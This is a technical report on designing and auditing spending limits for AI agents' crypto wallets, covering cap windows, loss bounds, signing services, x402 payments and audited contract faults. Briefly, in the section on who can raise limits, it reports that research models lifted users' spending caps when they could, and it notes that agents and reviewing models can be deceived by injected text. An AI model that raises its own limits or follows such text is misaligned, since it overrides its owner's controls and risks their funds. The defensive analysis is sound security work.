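For the agent's fixed window, t₀ is midnight UTC on 1 December and p is 86,400 seconds. At 10:00 on 3 December, 208,800 seconds have passed, so k is 2. If the last payment was on 2 December, the stored k is 1, and the contract sets S to zero before it adds the new payment. The contract only has to store k and S, however many payments the agent makes, so this costs less gas than storing and reading a rolling window's growing list.

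A streaming cap has an initial amount I, a growth rate r per second and a maximum M. The rate has to be a whole number of millionths of a dollar, so for a cap of 100 USDC a day, r would be 1,157, which comes to 99.96 USDC a day.

MetaMask has conditions for lifetime totals, number of uses, fixed windows and streaming. The Smart Sessions policy in Rhinestone's *getSpendingLimitsPolicy* caps the lifetime total for each token, and ether needs a separate policy. Biconomy's *Value Limit Policy* can cap ether in one transaction or across a whole session.

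Most recurring caps use fixed windows. Safe's *Set up and use spending limits* describes limits that apply once or reset after a period, and Candide's *How to Enable Spend Permissions with the Allowance Module* shows developers how to set up the module for these limits. The sample contract in ZKsync's *Daily spending limit account* stores the limit, the amount still available and a reset time. Chainlink's *Volume Rate Policy* divides the current time by the window length, so a one-day window resets at midnight UTC. *TIP-1011* specifies limits built into the protocol of Tempo, a blockchain for payments. Their first window starts when the owner authorizes the key, so a key authorized at 15:00 gets a new daily allowance at 15:00.

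A counter can also include payments that never happened. Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze (2025), in *Metamask Delegation Framework April 2025*, found that a MetaMask counter adds the amount before the transfer, and that nothing later checks the token's return value. Most tokens revert when a transfer fails, which also undoes the count. But some only return "false", and the agent then loses part of its allowance without paying anyone. MetaMask added a warning to its documentation.

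### Limits that are called rolling

Spend Permissions use fixed windows, although Coinbase, the company behind Base, tells developers that they support "advanced rolling windows". The contract stores the start, end and total for one period, and the amount of spending that is more than 24 hours old can't be calculated from a single total. Base's *getPermissionStatus* calculates the start of the next period as one second after the current one ends.

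Starknet Agentic's *Agent Account* describes an account for Starknet, a layer-2 network that runs a different kind of program from Ethereum. It describes the account's limits as "24-hour rolling caps", but also explains that the period resets after 86,400 seconds. The spending counter usefully includes token approvals, which many others omit, so an agent that tried to approve a stranger to spend 10,000 USDC would exceed the cap.

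OpenZeppelin's *Policies* describes a true rolling limit on Stellar, a separate blockchain. The contract records each transfer and deletes records older than the window before it checks a new one. It can hold 815 records, and when the list is full, it rejects further transfers until an old record can be deleted. With a cap of 100 USDC a day, an agent whose payments averaged less than about 12 cents would reach the record limit before the spending cap. If each payment were one cent, it could spend only 8.15 USDC a day. A thief could also fill the list with tiny payments to block the agent for a day.

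Rolling windows are easier to provide off the chain, where storage is cheap. The wallet company Cobo offers windows of 1 hour, 24 hours, 7 days and 30 days, counted back from each operation (*Spend limits*). Privy, another wallet service, allows any length from 1 to 72 hours (*Stateful policies*).

### The worst case for a fixed window

Let A be the cap, p the window length and D the time from the first bad payment until the owner's revocation takes effect. The thief can spend A in every window that falls even partly within D. If the theft starts exactly at a reset, it covers D/p windows, rounded up. If it starts just before a reset, it can reach one more. The worst case is therefore:

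**Loss ≤ A × (D/p rounded up, plus one)**

For the data-buying agent, A is 100 USDC and p is one day:

- **A few seconds:** D/p rounds up to 1, so the thief can take 200 USDC. They make five payments of 20 USDC in the last block before midnight and five more in the next block, 12 seconds later.
- **36 hours:** D/p is 1.5 and rounds up to 2, so the limit is 300 USDC. A thief who starts at 23:59 on Monday can spend 100 USDC then, 100 on Tuesday and 100 on Wednesday morning.
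- **30 days:** The formula gives 3,100 USDC, but the agent's permission starts and ends at midnight, together with the windows. It therefore covers exactly 30 of them, and the limit is 3,000. A permission that ran from noon to noon would touch 31 windows and allow the full 3,100.

Anyone can read the reset time from the chain, so a thief can wait for it. These figures count all money leaving the account, including the agent's own purchases. With the supplier list in place, the thief can only overpay the three suppliers, and gains nothing unless one of them is an accomplice.

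The bound depends on D being finite, so the optional expiry date on a MetaMask permission matters. A lifetime total also limits losses, and Sui, another blockchain, lets an owner combine one with a recurring limit. If the owner of the data-buying account added a lifetime total of 1,500 USDC, an unnoticed theft could take at most that amount instead of 3,000.

Changing a cap in the middle of a window can raise the loss. Under Tempo's rules, a new limit also replaces the amount remaining in the current window. If the agent has spent its full 100 USDC and the owner then halves the cap, the agent can spend another 50 USDC before the reset. An owner who suspects theft should revoke the key or set the cap to zero.

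A per-payment cap of 20 USDC does not reduce any of these totals. The thief just needs ten payments instead of two to take 200 USDC. Alone, the cap sets no limit over time, because 500 payments of 20 USDC empty the 10,000 USDC account, and one batch can contain many payments. It limits the total if the owner also caps the number of payments. For example, 150 payments of up to 20 USDC can't exceed 3,000 USDC. The per-payment cap is mainly useful against mistakes. If the agent misplaces a decimal point, it can lose at most 20 USDC on that payment, not the whole day's allowance.

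### Rolling windows, streaming and buckets

A rolling window removes the extra window from the formula, so the loss is at most A × ⌈D/p⌉. Payments can total at most 100 USDC in any 24-hour period.

A streaming cap has no reset to exploit, but its unspent allowance builds up even while the agent is buying. An agent that spends 30 USDC a day from a stream of 100 USDC a day has 1,400 USDC available after 20 days. MetaMask's maximum for streaming doesn't prevent this, because it limits the total that the stream ever releases, not the amount available at any one time.

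Gnosis Guild's *Allowances*, which Zodiac Roles uses, lets the owner set how much a refilling allowance gains at each interval and the most it can accumulate. If both are 100 USDC and the interval is a day, it works the same as a fixed daily window. With smaller steps, such as 2.50 USDC an hour up to 40 USDC, spending in any 24-hour period cannot exceed 40 + 24 × 2.50 = 100 USDC.

An owner who has only fixed windows can get a similar result by making them shorter. With a cap of 20 USDC per six hours, any 24-hour period overlaps at most five windows, so the agent can again spend at most 100 USDC in that period.

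| Cap | Most that can leave in seconds | In 36 hours | Over the 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 100 USDC per day | 200 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Fixed, 20 USDC per six hours | 40 | 140 | 2,400 |
| Rolling, 100 USDC per 24 hours | 100 | 200 | 3,000 |
| Streaming, 100 USDC per day, nothing saved up | Almost 0 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Streaming, 1,400 USDC saved up | 1,400 | 1,550 | 3,000 |
| Refilling, 2.50 USDC per hour up to 40 | 42.50 | 130 | About 1,840 |

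The tighter caps also restrict the agent more. With six-hour windows, it can buy only one 20 USDC filing per window, or at most 80 USDC of data per day. With the refilling allowance, it can buy two filings at once, but then has to wait eight hours for the next, and it can't average more than about 60 USDC a day. A rolling window suits this agent better because it lets the agent spend the whole 100 USDC in one busy morning. But few Ethereum contracts offer one, and in ERC-4337 the check has to run in the execution phase because validation code can't read the current time.

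### One budget, several counters

The figures so far assume a single counter, but each key, token and chain usually has its own. Safe sets limits per spender and per token, and Tempo keeps a separate counter for each combination of account, key and token. MetaMask's *Allowance exceeded* explains that the company's contracts record spending under the hash of each signed permission, so a second permission has a separate allowance.

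Suppose the owner runs three data-buying agents and keeps both USDC and DAI, another dollar stablecoin, on Base and on Arbitrum. If each agent has a daily cap of 100 units of each token on each chain, there are 12 separate counters (3 agents × 2 tokens × 2 chains). Together the agents can spend 1,200 dollars a day, although the owner may think of the limit as 100. They can spend 2,400 dollars within seconds around midnight, when the counters reset. The only other limit is the balance on each chain.

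When each token has its own cap, the possible daily loss grows with the number of tokens. According to Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze, MetaMask intended its multi-token cap to support up to 100 tokens in one permission. A cap worth $100 a day on each token would allow up to $10,000 a day in spending from an account that held all 100.

A spending cap that applies separately to each recipient can leave total spending unlimited. An example policy from Privy lets a wallet send up to 1,000 USDC to each recipient in 24 hours. The policy has no list of permitted recipients, so a thief could empty a 10,000 USDC wallet by sending 1,000 USDC to each of ten new addresses.

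The owner can use a shared counter for several keys on one chain. In Zodiac Roles, the owner defines an allowance once, and the rules for different roles can refer to it. In MetaMask's system, the second account that lets three suppliers share a cap can also let several agents share one.

Several tokens can share a budget only if the contract can convert them into a common unit. It could count each USDC or DAI as one dollar and add the amounts, but it would need a price for other tokens.

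A budget across chains is harder to enforce because a contract on Base can't read a counter on Arbitrum. Biconomy advertises a single permission that works on all chains, which saves the owner from signing repeatedly, but each chain's contract still counts only its own payments. Checking the total by sending a message between chains before every payment would add delay and fees. The owner can instead divide the 100 USDC in advance, for example 60 for Base and 40 for Arbitrum, or keep the agent's money on one chain.

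A service that signs for every chain can keep one total for all of them, and Privy gives an example for ether. But Privy adds a payment to the total only after signing it, so several requests that arrive together can all pass. Twenty simultaneous requests for 20 USDC could spend 400 USDC under a cap of 100. Privy describes these policies as protection against disasters, not strict enforcement, and recommends low per-payment caps as well. (Card limits can overshoot too, as the card company behind Lithic's *Spend Limits* acknowledges.)

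### Caps in dollars

A cap in USDC is close enough to a cap in dollars, but the dollar value of a cap in ether changes with ether's price. At the September price of $2,484, a cap of 0.04 ETH a day is worth about $99. If the price rose by half, the same cap would allow about $149.

To enforce a cap in dollars, the contract or service multiplies the amount by the current price from a price feed. If that price is too low, the account can spend more than the cap. For example, if the feed still shows $2,000 when ether trades at $2,484, a $100 cap lets the account spend 0.05 ETH, worth $124. A price that is too high only blocks some legitimate payments.

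An attacker may be able to cause the error if the contract takes its price from a pool of tokens on an exchange, as some do, because a large sale moves the pool's price. The attacker could sell enough ether into a small pool to push ether's price there down to a tenth of the market price, have the agent's account pay them, and then buy the ether back. At that false price, a $100 cap would allow a payment of about $1,000 worth of ether. If the attacker can do all this in one transaction, they can borrow the ether for the sale and return it at the end.

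The feed may also have no price for a token, in which case Cobo's system skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed. This keeps agents working during an outage, but a thief could look for a token in the wallet that has no price. Refusing the payment is safer, although it would stop legitimate purchases until the feed recovered. An owner can reduce the problem by adding a cap in the token's own units, such as 0.06 ETH a day, which needs no price. Rejecting old prices and using the higher of two independent ones also helps.

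A contract can convert an amount into dollars only if it can find the amount. In the forum thread *OZ Smart Account Builder on Stellar*, a developer wanted to cap the amount an account could claim from a lending service. The `claim` function returned the amount instead of taking it as an argument, so no rule that inspected the call beforehand could limit it. A swap can have the same problem, because the amount that leaves may depend on the exchange rate at that moment.

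A hook can instead measure the change in the account's balance. A spending limit for the Osmosis blockchain, listed on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, counts that change as the amount spent, so it works even with functions its developers have never seen.

Balance checks miss token approvals, and they measure only the net change in a balance. If the account pays 100 USDC and receives 90 in the same transaction, the check records 10. Conversely, if the account swaps 90 USDC for ether of equal value, a cap on USDC counts the full 90 as spent, even though the owner is no poorer. MetaMask's balance condition checks each operation separately and keeps no running total, so the owner needs a separate daily cap.

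### Choosing the cap and the window

By the same formula, if the owner can accept a loss of L, the cap should be no more than L divided by (D/p rounded up, plus one). An owner who could accept a loss of 300 USDC, and would notice a theft and revoke the key within 36 hours, could set a daily cap of 300 ÷ 3 = 100 USDC. If they checked the account only once a week, the cap would have to be 300 ÷ 8 = 37.50 USDC, less than the price of two filings.

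The cap also has to leave room for normal spending. Say the agent spends about 50 USDC on an ordinary working day, 90 on its busiest day and 250 in a typical week. A daily cap of 100 USDC or a weekly cap of 300 would both allow this, but they limit theft differently:

| Time until the owner stops the agent | 100 USDC per day | 300 USDC per week | Both caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few seconds | 200 | 600 | 200 |
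| 36 hours | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| 7 days | 800 | 600 | 600 |
| 14 days | 1,500 | 900 | 900 |

The daily cap limits losses more than the weekly cap if the owner notices the theft quickly, but less if the theft goes unnoticed. Using both gives the lower figure in every row. Cobo lets owners apply several time windows at once.

In the MetaMask contract code that Yaroshuk and Kobakhidze quote, two fixed-window conditions of the same type in one signed permission would share a counter. The first condition to run would set the counter's window length and limit, the second would count the same payment again, and one of the two caps would never apply. The owner can avoid this by giving their own second account a permission with the weekly cap, then using that account to give the agent a permission with the daily cap, because each permission has its own counter.

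Faster detection often reduces losses more than a lower cap does. Tempo requires an event, a public log entry, for every payment that counts towards a limit, showing the amount and how much of the limit remains. A monitoring program could watch these events and alert the owner when the agent had spent 80 USDC in a day. If the owner then revoked the key within minutes, the worst-case loss would be 200 USDC, compared with 800 USDC for an owner who checked weekly.

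A low cap also blocks legitimate purchases. The agent might miss a filing it needs for a valuation, or the owner might have to stop work to approve a higher limit. Base's and MetaMask's developer tools let the agent check its remaining allowance before it orders anything, which can prevent some of these problems. When Cobo's system refuses a payment, it reports when enough allowance will be available again, so the agent can decide whether to wait. Cobo can also hold large payments for the owner's review instead of refusing them.

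An owner can roughly compare the two costs. If the owner needs 36 hours to react, raising the daily cap from 100 to 150 USDC adds 50 × 3 = 150 USDC to the worst-case loss. If they estimate a 1 per cent chance that the key is stolen during the 30 days, the higher cap adds at most 1.50 USDC to the expected loss. Raising the cap is worthwhile if the lower cap would block even one purchase and missing it would cost the owner more than that. For an owner who needs a week to react, the higher cap adds 400 USDC to the worst-case loss and up to 4 USDC to the expected loss.

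## What on-chain rules cannot express, and policy engines that check off the chain

Caps and an allowlist can stop the data-buying agent from overspending or paying a stranger. But the owner probably also wants it to pay fair prices, avoid buying the same filing twice and receive the data it pays for. Whether the account can enforce each of these requirements depends on where the relevant facts are.

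A contract can read the recipient and the amount from the call, and it can read balances, spending counters and the time of the latest block from chain state, the information that the network's computers keep. Facts from elsewhere can reach a contract through an oracle, which *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes as a link between contracts and outside resources such as web servers. Other facts exist only in the owner's files, on a supplier's server or in somebody's judgement, and a contract cannot read them.

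### Sorting an owner's instructions

| Instruction | Where the fact is | Can the account enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only these three suppliers | The call | Yes |
| Pay at most 20 USDC at a time | The call | Yes |
| Spend at most 100 USDC a day | Chain state | Yes, with a counter |
| Always leave 2,000 USDC in the account | Chain state | Yes, except for withdrawals under earlier token approvals |
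| Never swap tokens at worse than the market price | A price feed | Yes, if the feed is right |
| Pay nobody on a sanctions list | A feed of listed addresses | Yes, but a new address gets through |
| Buy only when the stock exchange is open | A calendar | Yes, if the owner stores the dates in advance |
| Never pay more for a filing than other sellers charge | Sellers' websites | No, unless somebody publishes the prices as a feed |
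| Buy nothing I already own | The owner's files | Only in part |
| Pay only if the data arrived | The agent's computer | Only if someone the owner trusts confirms it |
| Buy only filings that help with this valuation | Somebody's judgement | No |

The rule "never pay above the market price" could fall under either of two rows in this table, depending on what the agent is buying. Ether trades constantly on public exchanges, so a feed can report its price. A company filing has no such market, and two sellers may offer different versions of it.

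An account cannot enforce "nothing I already own" because a `transfer` call has no field for the item. The account could require the agent to include an item number and refuse any number it had seen before, but the agent could give the wrong number, or a seller could list the same filing under a new one. The account would also have no record of filings that the owner bought elsewhere.

An owner can often make an instruction enforceable by making it narrower. Instead of "don't overpay", the owner could store a maximum price for each supplier, such as 12 USDC for one that has always charged 12. The agent then couldn't buy a more expensive report from that supplier, even if it were worth the money.

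### Harmful sequences of permitted payments

Even when the account can read every fact it needs, checking payments one at a time misses harm that builds up over several. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026) criticizes Cloudflare's wallet for agents for this. The wallet's spending controls apply to single payments, so the application using it has to watch for harmful combinations.

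Suppose a rule lets an agent swap between USDC and DAI at up to 1 per cent worse than the market price. One swap of 10,000 USDC loses at most 100 USDC, which the owner might accept as a trading cost. But if an attacker persuades the agent to swap back and forth 70 times, and each swap loses the full 1 per cent, less than half of the money is left, even though every swap satisfies the rule. An attacker who supplies the tokens on the other side of the trades can collect most of what the agent loses.

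A daily cap on the amount swapped would fix this. With a cap of 1,000 USDC, the loss can't exceed 10 USDC a day. But the owner has to anticipate the sequence and choose a total that captures it.

The data-buying agent could similarly buy the same filing from all three suppliers. At 20 USDC each, the purchases fit the supplier list and both caps, but the owner pays 60 USDC for one useful file. The problem is worse when one agent hires others. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that checking who was authorized is no longer enough, because each significant step in such a chain must also stay within the owner's instructions. Two hired agents with separate permissions could each buy the same filing without breaking any rule, even though the owner wanted only one copy.

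### Paying for data that never arrives

The data travels separately from the payment. Many services that sell to agents use x402, a protocol for charging for web requests. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *402 Payment Required*, the server answers a request with its payment terms, the agent returns a signed authorization, and the server reports the settlement. A company acting as a facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the gas. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) points out that x402 does not confirm delivery or limit how much an agent may spend.

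These payments also bypass most of an account's limits, because the agent only signs a message. If the payer is a key-controlled account, no account code runs. If it is a smart account, the token contract may be able to call it to check the signature, but the account can't add the payment to a daily total.

It might seem that the public record of past payments could at least identify sellers who deliver. EconoTimes reported 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, which suggests a busy market. These figures come from Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, who wanted to find out how much of this activity was genuine. They proceeded as follows:

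1. They collected the 140.3 million USDC transfers on Base that used a signed authorization between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026.
2. They kept the 136.7 million that came through 129 addresses belonging to 30 known facilitators, because nothing on the chain marks a payment as x402.
3. They traced where the payers' money came from and where the recipients sent it, and grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or a distinctive address pattern.
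4. They sorted each payment by whether it left its group.

The second step removed less than 3 per cent of the transfers but 94 per cent of their value, so the dollar total depends heavily on the list of facilitators. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), which collected its data on 3 August, also had to identify x402 payments by the addresses that facilitators publish.

| Group | Share of payments | Share of value |
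|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money stayed in a closed loop | 21.20% | 54.08% |
| Internal: payer and recipient were in the same linked group | 63.78% | 16.82% |
| Unattributed: the payment went outside any known group | 15.02% | 29.09% |

Three wallets made 27 million payments to themselves in November 2025. A self-payment leaves the balance unchanged, so the same dollar can add to the total any number of times. Another funder sent money to 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, and that recipient sent 98 per cent of the money back to the funder.

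Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 of unattributed payments to services listed in Coinbase's public catalogue. Their upper bound for genuine activity is $20.3 million, over a hundred times as much. They could not narrow this range because the catalogue may omit legitimate services, and a company that manages many customers' wallets can look like one operator paying itself. In their summary, they describe 85 per cent of the payments as operators paying their own addresses, but their definition of the internal group doesn't support so strong a claim. The transfers also don't show whether an AI agent made a payment or whether the seller delivered anything.

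An owner therefore shouldn't let an agent trust a seller just because it has received many payments. By the study's central estimate, the gas for one payment costs about a quarter of a cent, and the facilitator pays it. A dishonest seller could build a history of 10,000 sales for $26 in gas, covered by the facilitator, plus any fee the facilitator charges. The largest facilitator began charging a fee on 1 January 2026, and the number of payments fell sharply that day, although some of the biggest groups of wallets were also winding down around then.

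A contract can make payment depend on delivery by holding the money until a person or program confirms that the data arrived. Whoever or whatever confirms delivery must be honest and hard to deceive. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) reports a plan for AI and human arbitrators on Circle's Arc network to decide whether to release payment for disputed work. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, did not describe the system as live. Fortune (2026) describes a proposed protocol called ARS, which would set out how to lock funds, file claims and reimburse users when an agent fails. Its designers say the hard part will be pricing the risk.

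Arbitration has to be very cheap to make sense for a 20 USDC filing. Card customers can often dispute a charge, but a USDC transfer has no such step. For small purchases, it may be enough for the agent to buy one filing at a time and stop using any supplier that fails to deliver. The owner then loses at most 20 USDC to each bad supplier.

### Services that check before signing

Software outside the chain can apply that rule because it can keep a list of purchases and test whether a file opens. It can also inspect an x402 authorization before anyone signs it. But the software can enforce a rule only if the agent can't sign without it, so companies that offer such checks usually control the signing key or part of it.

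**Circle.** The key to a Circle agent wallet consists of two shares, and signing requires both. The agent never gets either share, and Circle says it can't move the money without the owner's authorization. The owner can set caps per transaction, day, week and month, none larger than the next. For the data-buying agent, these might be 20, 100, 300 and 1,000 USDC. If the owner sets no caps, the default is 100 USDC a month.

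The caps count token approvals at their full amount, so approving a stranger for 10,000 USDC would fail. An approval for 20 USDC also takes 20 off the day's allowance, even if the seller withdraws only 5. The owner can restrict which contracts the agent calls and, separately, who receives transfers and approvals. The contract list alone is not enough, because allowing the USDC contract also allows approvals to any address.

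Circle's spending caps leave several gaps. They cover only USDC and the euro stablecoin EURC, but the wallet can hold other tokens, so Circle also recommends a contract allowlist on every chain. An address that the wallet has already approved to spend a token can withdraw it without any check by Circle. A global limit applies on every supported Ethereum-compatible chain, but Circle's instructions leave unclear whether the chains share one total. A limit of 100 USDC a day might therefore allow 100 on each chain, so an owner should check before relying on it.

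Circle's *Agent Platform Terms of Use* (2026) also promises less than the product pages suggest. The limits are "not guaranteed to prevent all unintended transactions in all circumstances", for example because of software errors or requests that arrive at the same moment. If a transaction has no fixed amount when the agent requests it, the limits may not apply, and Circle may only notify the owner afterwards. According to the website Stablecoin Insider, the policies do not cover keys that the owner imports from another wallet.

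Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* advertises caps per session and per transaction, and automatic screening for risky recipients. The keys stay on Coinbase's systems. The stablecoin company Eco says Coinbase's servers check the limits before an enclave, an isolated part of a computer, produces the signature. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)*, about a related product, says policies are "enforced at the enclave layer". If someone broke into Coinbase's servers, a check outside the enclave would be easier to bypass than one inside it.

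Coinbase's *Policy Engine* accepts or rejects signing requests for the company's developer wallets by destination, value and network. An account can have one policy of its own and one that covers the whole project, and Coinbase evaluates the project's policy first. The engine can also check user operations for smart accounts, so an owner can combine it with limits in a contract. Coinbase notes that a rule capping the dollar value of a transaction works only on live networks. Circle's limits also work only on live networks, so owners have to test either kind with real money.

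**Privy** refuses any request that no rule allows. This default is safe because it blocks any type of request the owner forgot to mention. One matching "deny" rule also overrides any number of "allow" rules. However, Privy updates its running totals only after signing, so simultaneous requests can exceed a cap.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) avoids that problem in AgentCore, its platform for running agents, which can use Coinbase and Privy wallets. According to AWS's *Enable safe agentic payments with built-in guardrails using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, the service deducts each payment from the session's budget before signing and restores the amount if signing fails. If 80 of a session's 100 USDC have been spent and two requests for 20 arrive together, the first deduction leaves nothing for the second request.

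Companies' descriptions often leave unclear what enforces these limits. Circle says its policies are "enforced at the wallet layer", which readers could easily take to mean that a smart contract enforces them.

| Service | What the company enforces | What a contract enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Circle agent wallets | The four caps, the address lists and sanctions screening | The token's own rules, such as the size of an approval |
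| Coinbase Agentic Wallets | Session and transaction caps, and screening | The token's own rules |
| Coinbase Spend Permissions | Nothing needed for the cap itself | The allowance per period and the expiry date |
| Privy policies | Rules on each request, and running totals | The token's own rules |
| AWS AgentCore payments | The session's budget and expiry time | The token's own rules |

Coinbase's Agentic Wallets and Spend Permissions are especially easy to confuse. An owner who sets a session cap in an Agentic Wallet relies on Coinbase to apply it. With a Spend Permission, which the owner signs, the manager contract checks every withdrawal, so the cap holds even if Coinbase's servers fail.

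### Comparing the two places of enforcement

| | Rules in the account | Rules in a signing service |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The contract's code and whoever holds the owner key | The company's staff, software and security |
| Visibility | Anyone can inspect the rules and how the account applies them | The owner sees the settings but not necessarily the code behind them |
| Privacy | The rules are public | The public can't read the rules, but the company sees every request |
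| Delay | The check is part of the payment | The check comes before the payment |
| Outage | Payments need the network and, for user operations, a bundler | Payments also need the company |

Public rules help the owner verify the account, but they also reveal information to others. A supplier that reads a cap of 20 USDC knows the most it can charge, and a competitor can find out which companies the owner buys data from. Private rules avoid this, although each completed payment is still visible on the chain.

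Delay is usually a minor concern. Coinbase says signing typically takes less than 200 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks. Delay matters more when a person has to approve the payment, or when the service uses a second AI model to review it.

An outage at Circle is more serious, because the wallet can't produce a signature and the owner may be unable to pay a supplier or move the money somewhere safer. Circle also reserves the right to delay or reject requests, and to introduce caps or temporary holds without notice. These powers could help during an attack, since a company can block a newly discovered scam within minutes, but they could also stop an agent halfway through a legitimate job.

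Off-chain engines can also let some actions bypass the rules, as executors do in a smart account. *Manage policies via the console*, which covers a wallet service sold by the payments company Ripple, says that sweeps, some signing actions and transfers using passkeys (a type of login credential) bypass the service's policies. An owner needs to ask about these exceptions, since there may be no public code to inspect.

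### Hard caps in the account, judgement outside it

On-chain rules and off-chain policy engines fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them. The account can cap spending at the most the owner is willing to lose, while off-chain software checks whether each payment within that limit makes sense.

For ordinary transfers, the smart account could require signatures from both the agent's session key and a checking service. The service would compare the item with the owner's files, look up other sellers' prices and confirm that the supplier's previous file had arrived. The account would separately enforce the supplier list and the caps. A thief with only the agent's key would still need the service's signature. If the key and the service were both compromised, the fixed daily cap would limit spending to 300 USDC in 36 hours, all of it to the three suppliers. If the service went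 offline, the agent would have to wait, but the owner could use the owner key to replace the service or move the money.

The outside service should be able to refuse a payment but never to override the account's caps. This matters especially if the service uses an AI model, because the text that deceived the agent may also deceive that model. At worst, the service then adds no protection, but the caps still limit the loss.

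The same arrangement doesn't work well for x402, where the payment is a signed message that the account can't count. The owner can instead keep most of the money in a smart account and let a contract release up to 100 USDC a day to a separate payment wallet, whose signing service checks each authorization. Fireblocks recommends a related design with a small balance, scheduled top-ups and a cap on the rate of spending. It calls the balance a "hard ceiling" because the agent can't spend more than the wallet holds, even if the policy fails.

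Suppose the payment wallet holds 100 USDC when a thief gains control of both the agent and the signing service. In 36 hours, the thief can take that 100 plus up to 300 in new withdrawals. If all 10,000 USDC had been in the payment wallet, the thief could have taken everything. The supplier list gives no protection, because only the compromised service enforced it.

The signing service can also help prevent duplicate purchases. Each authorization contains a 32-byte number, called a nonce, and the USDC contract rejects a second authorization from the same payer with the same nonce. Payment software normally picks the nonce at random, but the service could calculate it from the supplier's name and the filing's number. The contract would then reject a second payment for that filing, even if the service lost its own records. The same filing under another number would produce a different nonce,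 so the service would still have to compare the files to catch that duplicate.

In a hybrid, more things can block a legitimate payment, and the owner has to keep two sets of rules consistent. If the owner adds a fourth supplier to the service but not to the account, every payment to that supplier will fail. For an agent that spends a few dollars a month, a small prepaid wallet is probably enough. The extra work makes more sense when the account holds far more than the agent should ever spend.

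### Who can raise the limit

In either place, a cap protects the owner only if the agent can't change it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten frontier models, and nine of them lifted their users' spending caps when the means of approving a change were within their reach. The owner therefore has to know what those means are:

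| System | What can raise the limit |
|---|---|
| Smart account | The owner key |
| Account with EIP-7702 code | The owner key, which can also ignore the limit |
| Circle agent wallet | A code that Circle sends by email |
| Coinbase policy | An API key, a credential that lets software give commands to Coinbase |
| Ripple policy | API credentials with the right permission, unless the owner requires approval by a group |

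Circle asks for a new emailed code for each policy change, which helps if the agent can't read the email. Many people want an assistant that reads their email, so they need a separate mailbox for the codes that it can't open. Circle's guidance for agents, in skills.sh's *agent-wallet-policy*, says a human must supply the code and run the command in their own terminal. The advice is sound, but it reaches the model as text, so it has the same weakness as a spending rule in a prompt. Circle says it can't verify whether the owner authorized a request that carries valid credentials.

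API keys need similar care because developers often store them on the machine where the agent runs. Coinbase's *Update policy* describes a command, authenticated by an API key, that changes a policy for every account using it. Someone who obtained one key could therefore raise the limits for a whole group of agents. A stolen credential that can rewrite policies is an exception to Coinbase's advertised claim that its policies hold even if someone steals a credential. Ripple warns that without approval groups, anyone with suitable API credentials can enable a policy instantly, and it recommends adding human oversight.

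Separate storage doesn't help if the owner approves whatever the agent requests. The approval screen should display the old and new limits from the account itself, not from the agent's message. The account's code can also delay every limit increase by a day while letting reductions take effect at once. If a thief used the owner key to request a limit of 10,000 USDC, the owner would have a day to notice and cancel the request, as long as the same key couldn't remove the delay.

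## How limits have failed in code, and how they were repaired

A cap that the agent can't change still fails if the contract miscounts payments or if money can leave uncounted. Most of the evidence comes from audits, where security specialists search a contract's code for faults and rate them. The developers repair each fault or "acknowledge" it, which usually means they accept the risk. Firms rate faults on different scales, so the ratings below are only roughly comparable.

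### Counters that lost track

An early session-key module from Biconomy had a spending setting called `maxAmount`. Zellic's *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful* reports that the module checked each user operation against this maximum but kept no running total. An owner who set it to 100 USDC would expect the key to stop working after spending that much, but the key could send 100 USDC repeatedly to a recipient the session allowed until the key expired. One hundred such operations would have emptied a 10,000 USDC account.

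Zellic rated the flaw medium overall. It considered the severity critical but the likelihood low, because owners were supposed to give session keys only to trusted parties. That reasoning doesn't suit AI agents, since a stranger's message can deceive an agent the owner trusts. Biconomy implemented a fix and now offers policies that include spending limits and a cap on the number of actions.

Belenkov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Alchemy Modular Account*, found that an account from Alchemy kept a counter but could attach it to the wrong key. Each session key was supposed to have its own permissions. The contract numbered the keys from zero and used the number to choose where to store each key's record, but it cut off the number's last four bytes. The first 4.3 billion keys differ only in those bytes, so all of an account's keys shared one record. If the owner gave one agent a limit of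 100 USDC and then gave another a limit of 1,000, both agents got the 1,000 USDC limit. The auditors rated the flaw as high severity, and Alchemy fixed it by removing the extra data that had pushed the four bytes out.

Some errors hurt only the agent. In the same account, two add-on modules could each trigger the spending check, so a payment of 20 USDC would reduce the allowance by 40. Alchemy changed the account to run the check once.

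In September 2024, Holterhus and colleagues found seven high-severity faults in the core of Smart Sessions, one of which affected time limits. Each policy can return a start and end time, and the module was meant to combine the times from all policies, but in two places a later policy's result replaced an earlier one. An outright refusal still blocked the operation, but the module could lose a session's 30-day expiry when it went on to check the rules for `transfer`. Losing a start time would also have broken the daily cap that relies on day numbers, because the agent could have claimed the next day's allowance early.

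Another fault affected revocation. When an owner uninstalled the module, a loop deleted sessions from a list while stepping through it. Each deletion shortened the list, so the loop ran past the end with about half the sessions still in storage. Rhinestone, the developer, repaired all seven faults, and the reviewers checked the repairs.

Revocation failed again in the wallet Sequence, which outside researchers examined in a contest in October 2025. Code4rena's *Sequence Findings & Analysis Report* (2025) lists two high-severity and four medium-severity faults. A Sequence wallet's list of signers can be newer than the one on the chain, so the latest version is looked up through a separate contract. In one of the high-severity faults, a signature format let a signer switch off that lookup, so someone the owner had removed could still authorize operations under the old list. The report recommended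 that wallets reject such signatures.

### Token approvals spent later

Alchemy's session keys had a limit for each token that was meant to cover both transfers and approvals. For an approval, the account counted only the increase over the existing approval. If the agent had already approved a contract to withdraw 100 USDC, approving it for 100 again counted as zero.

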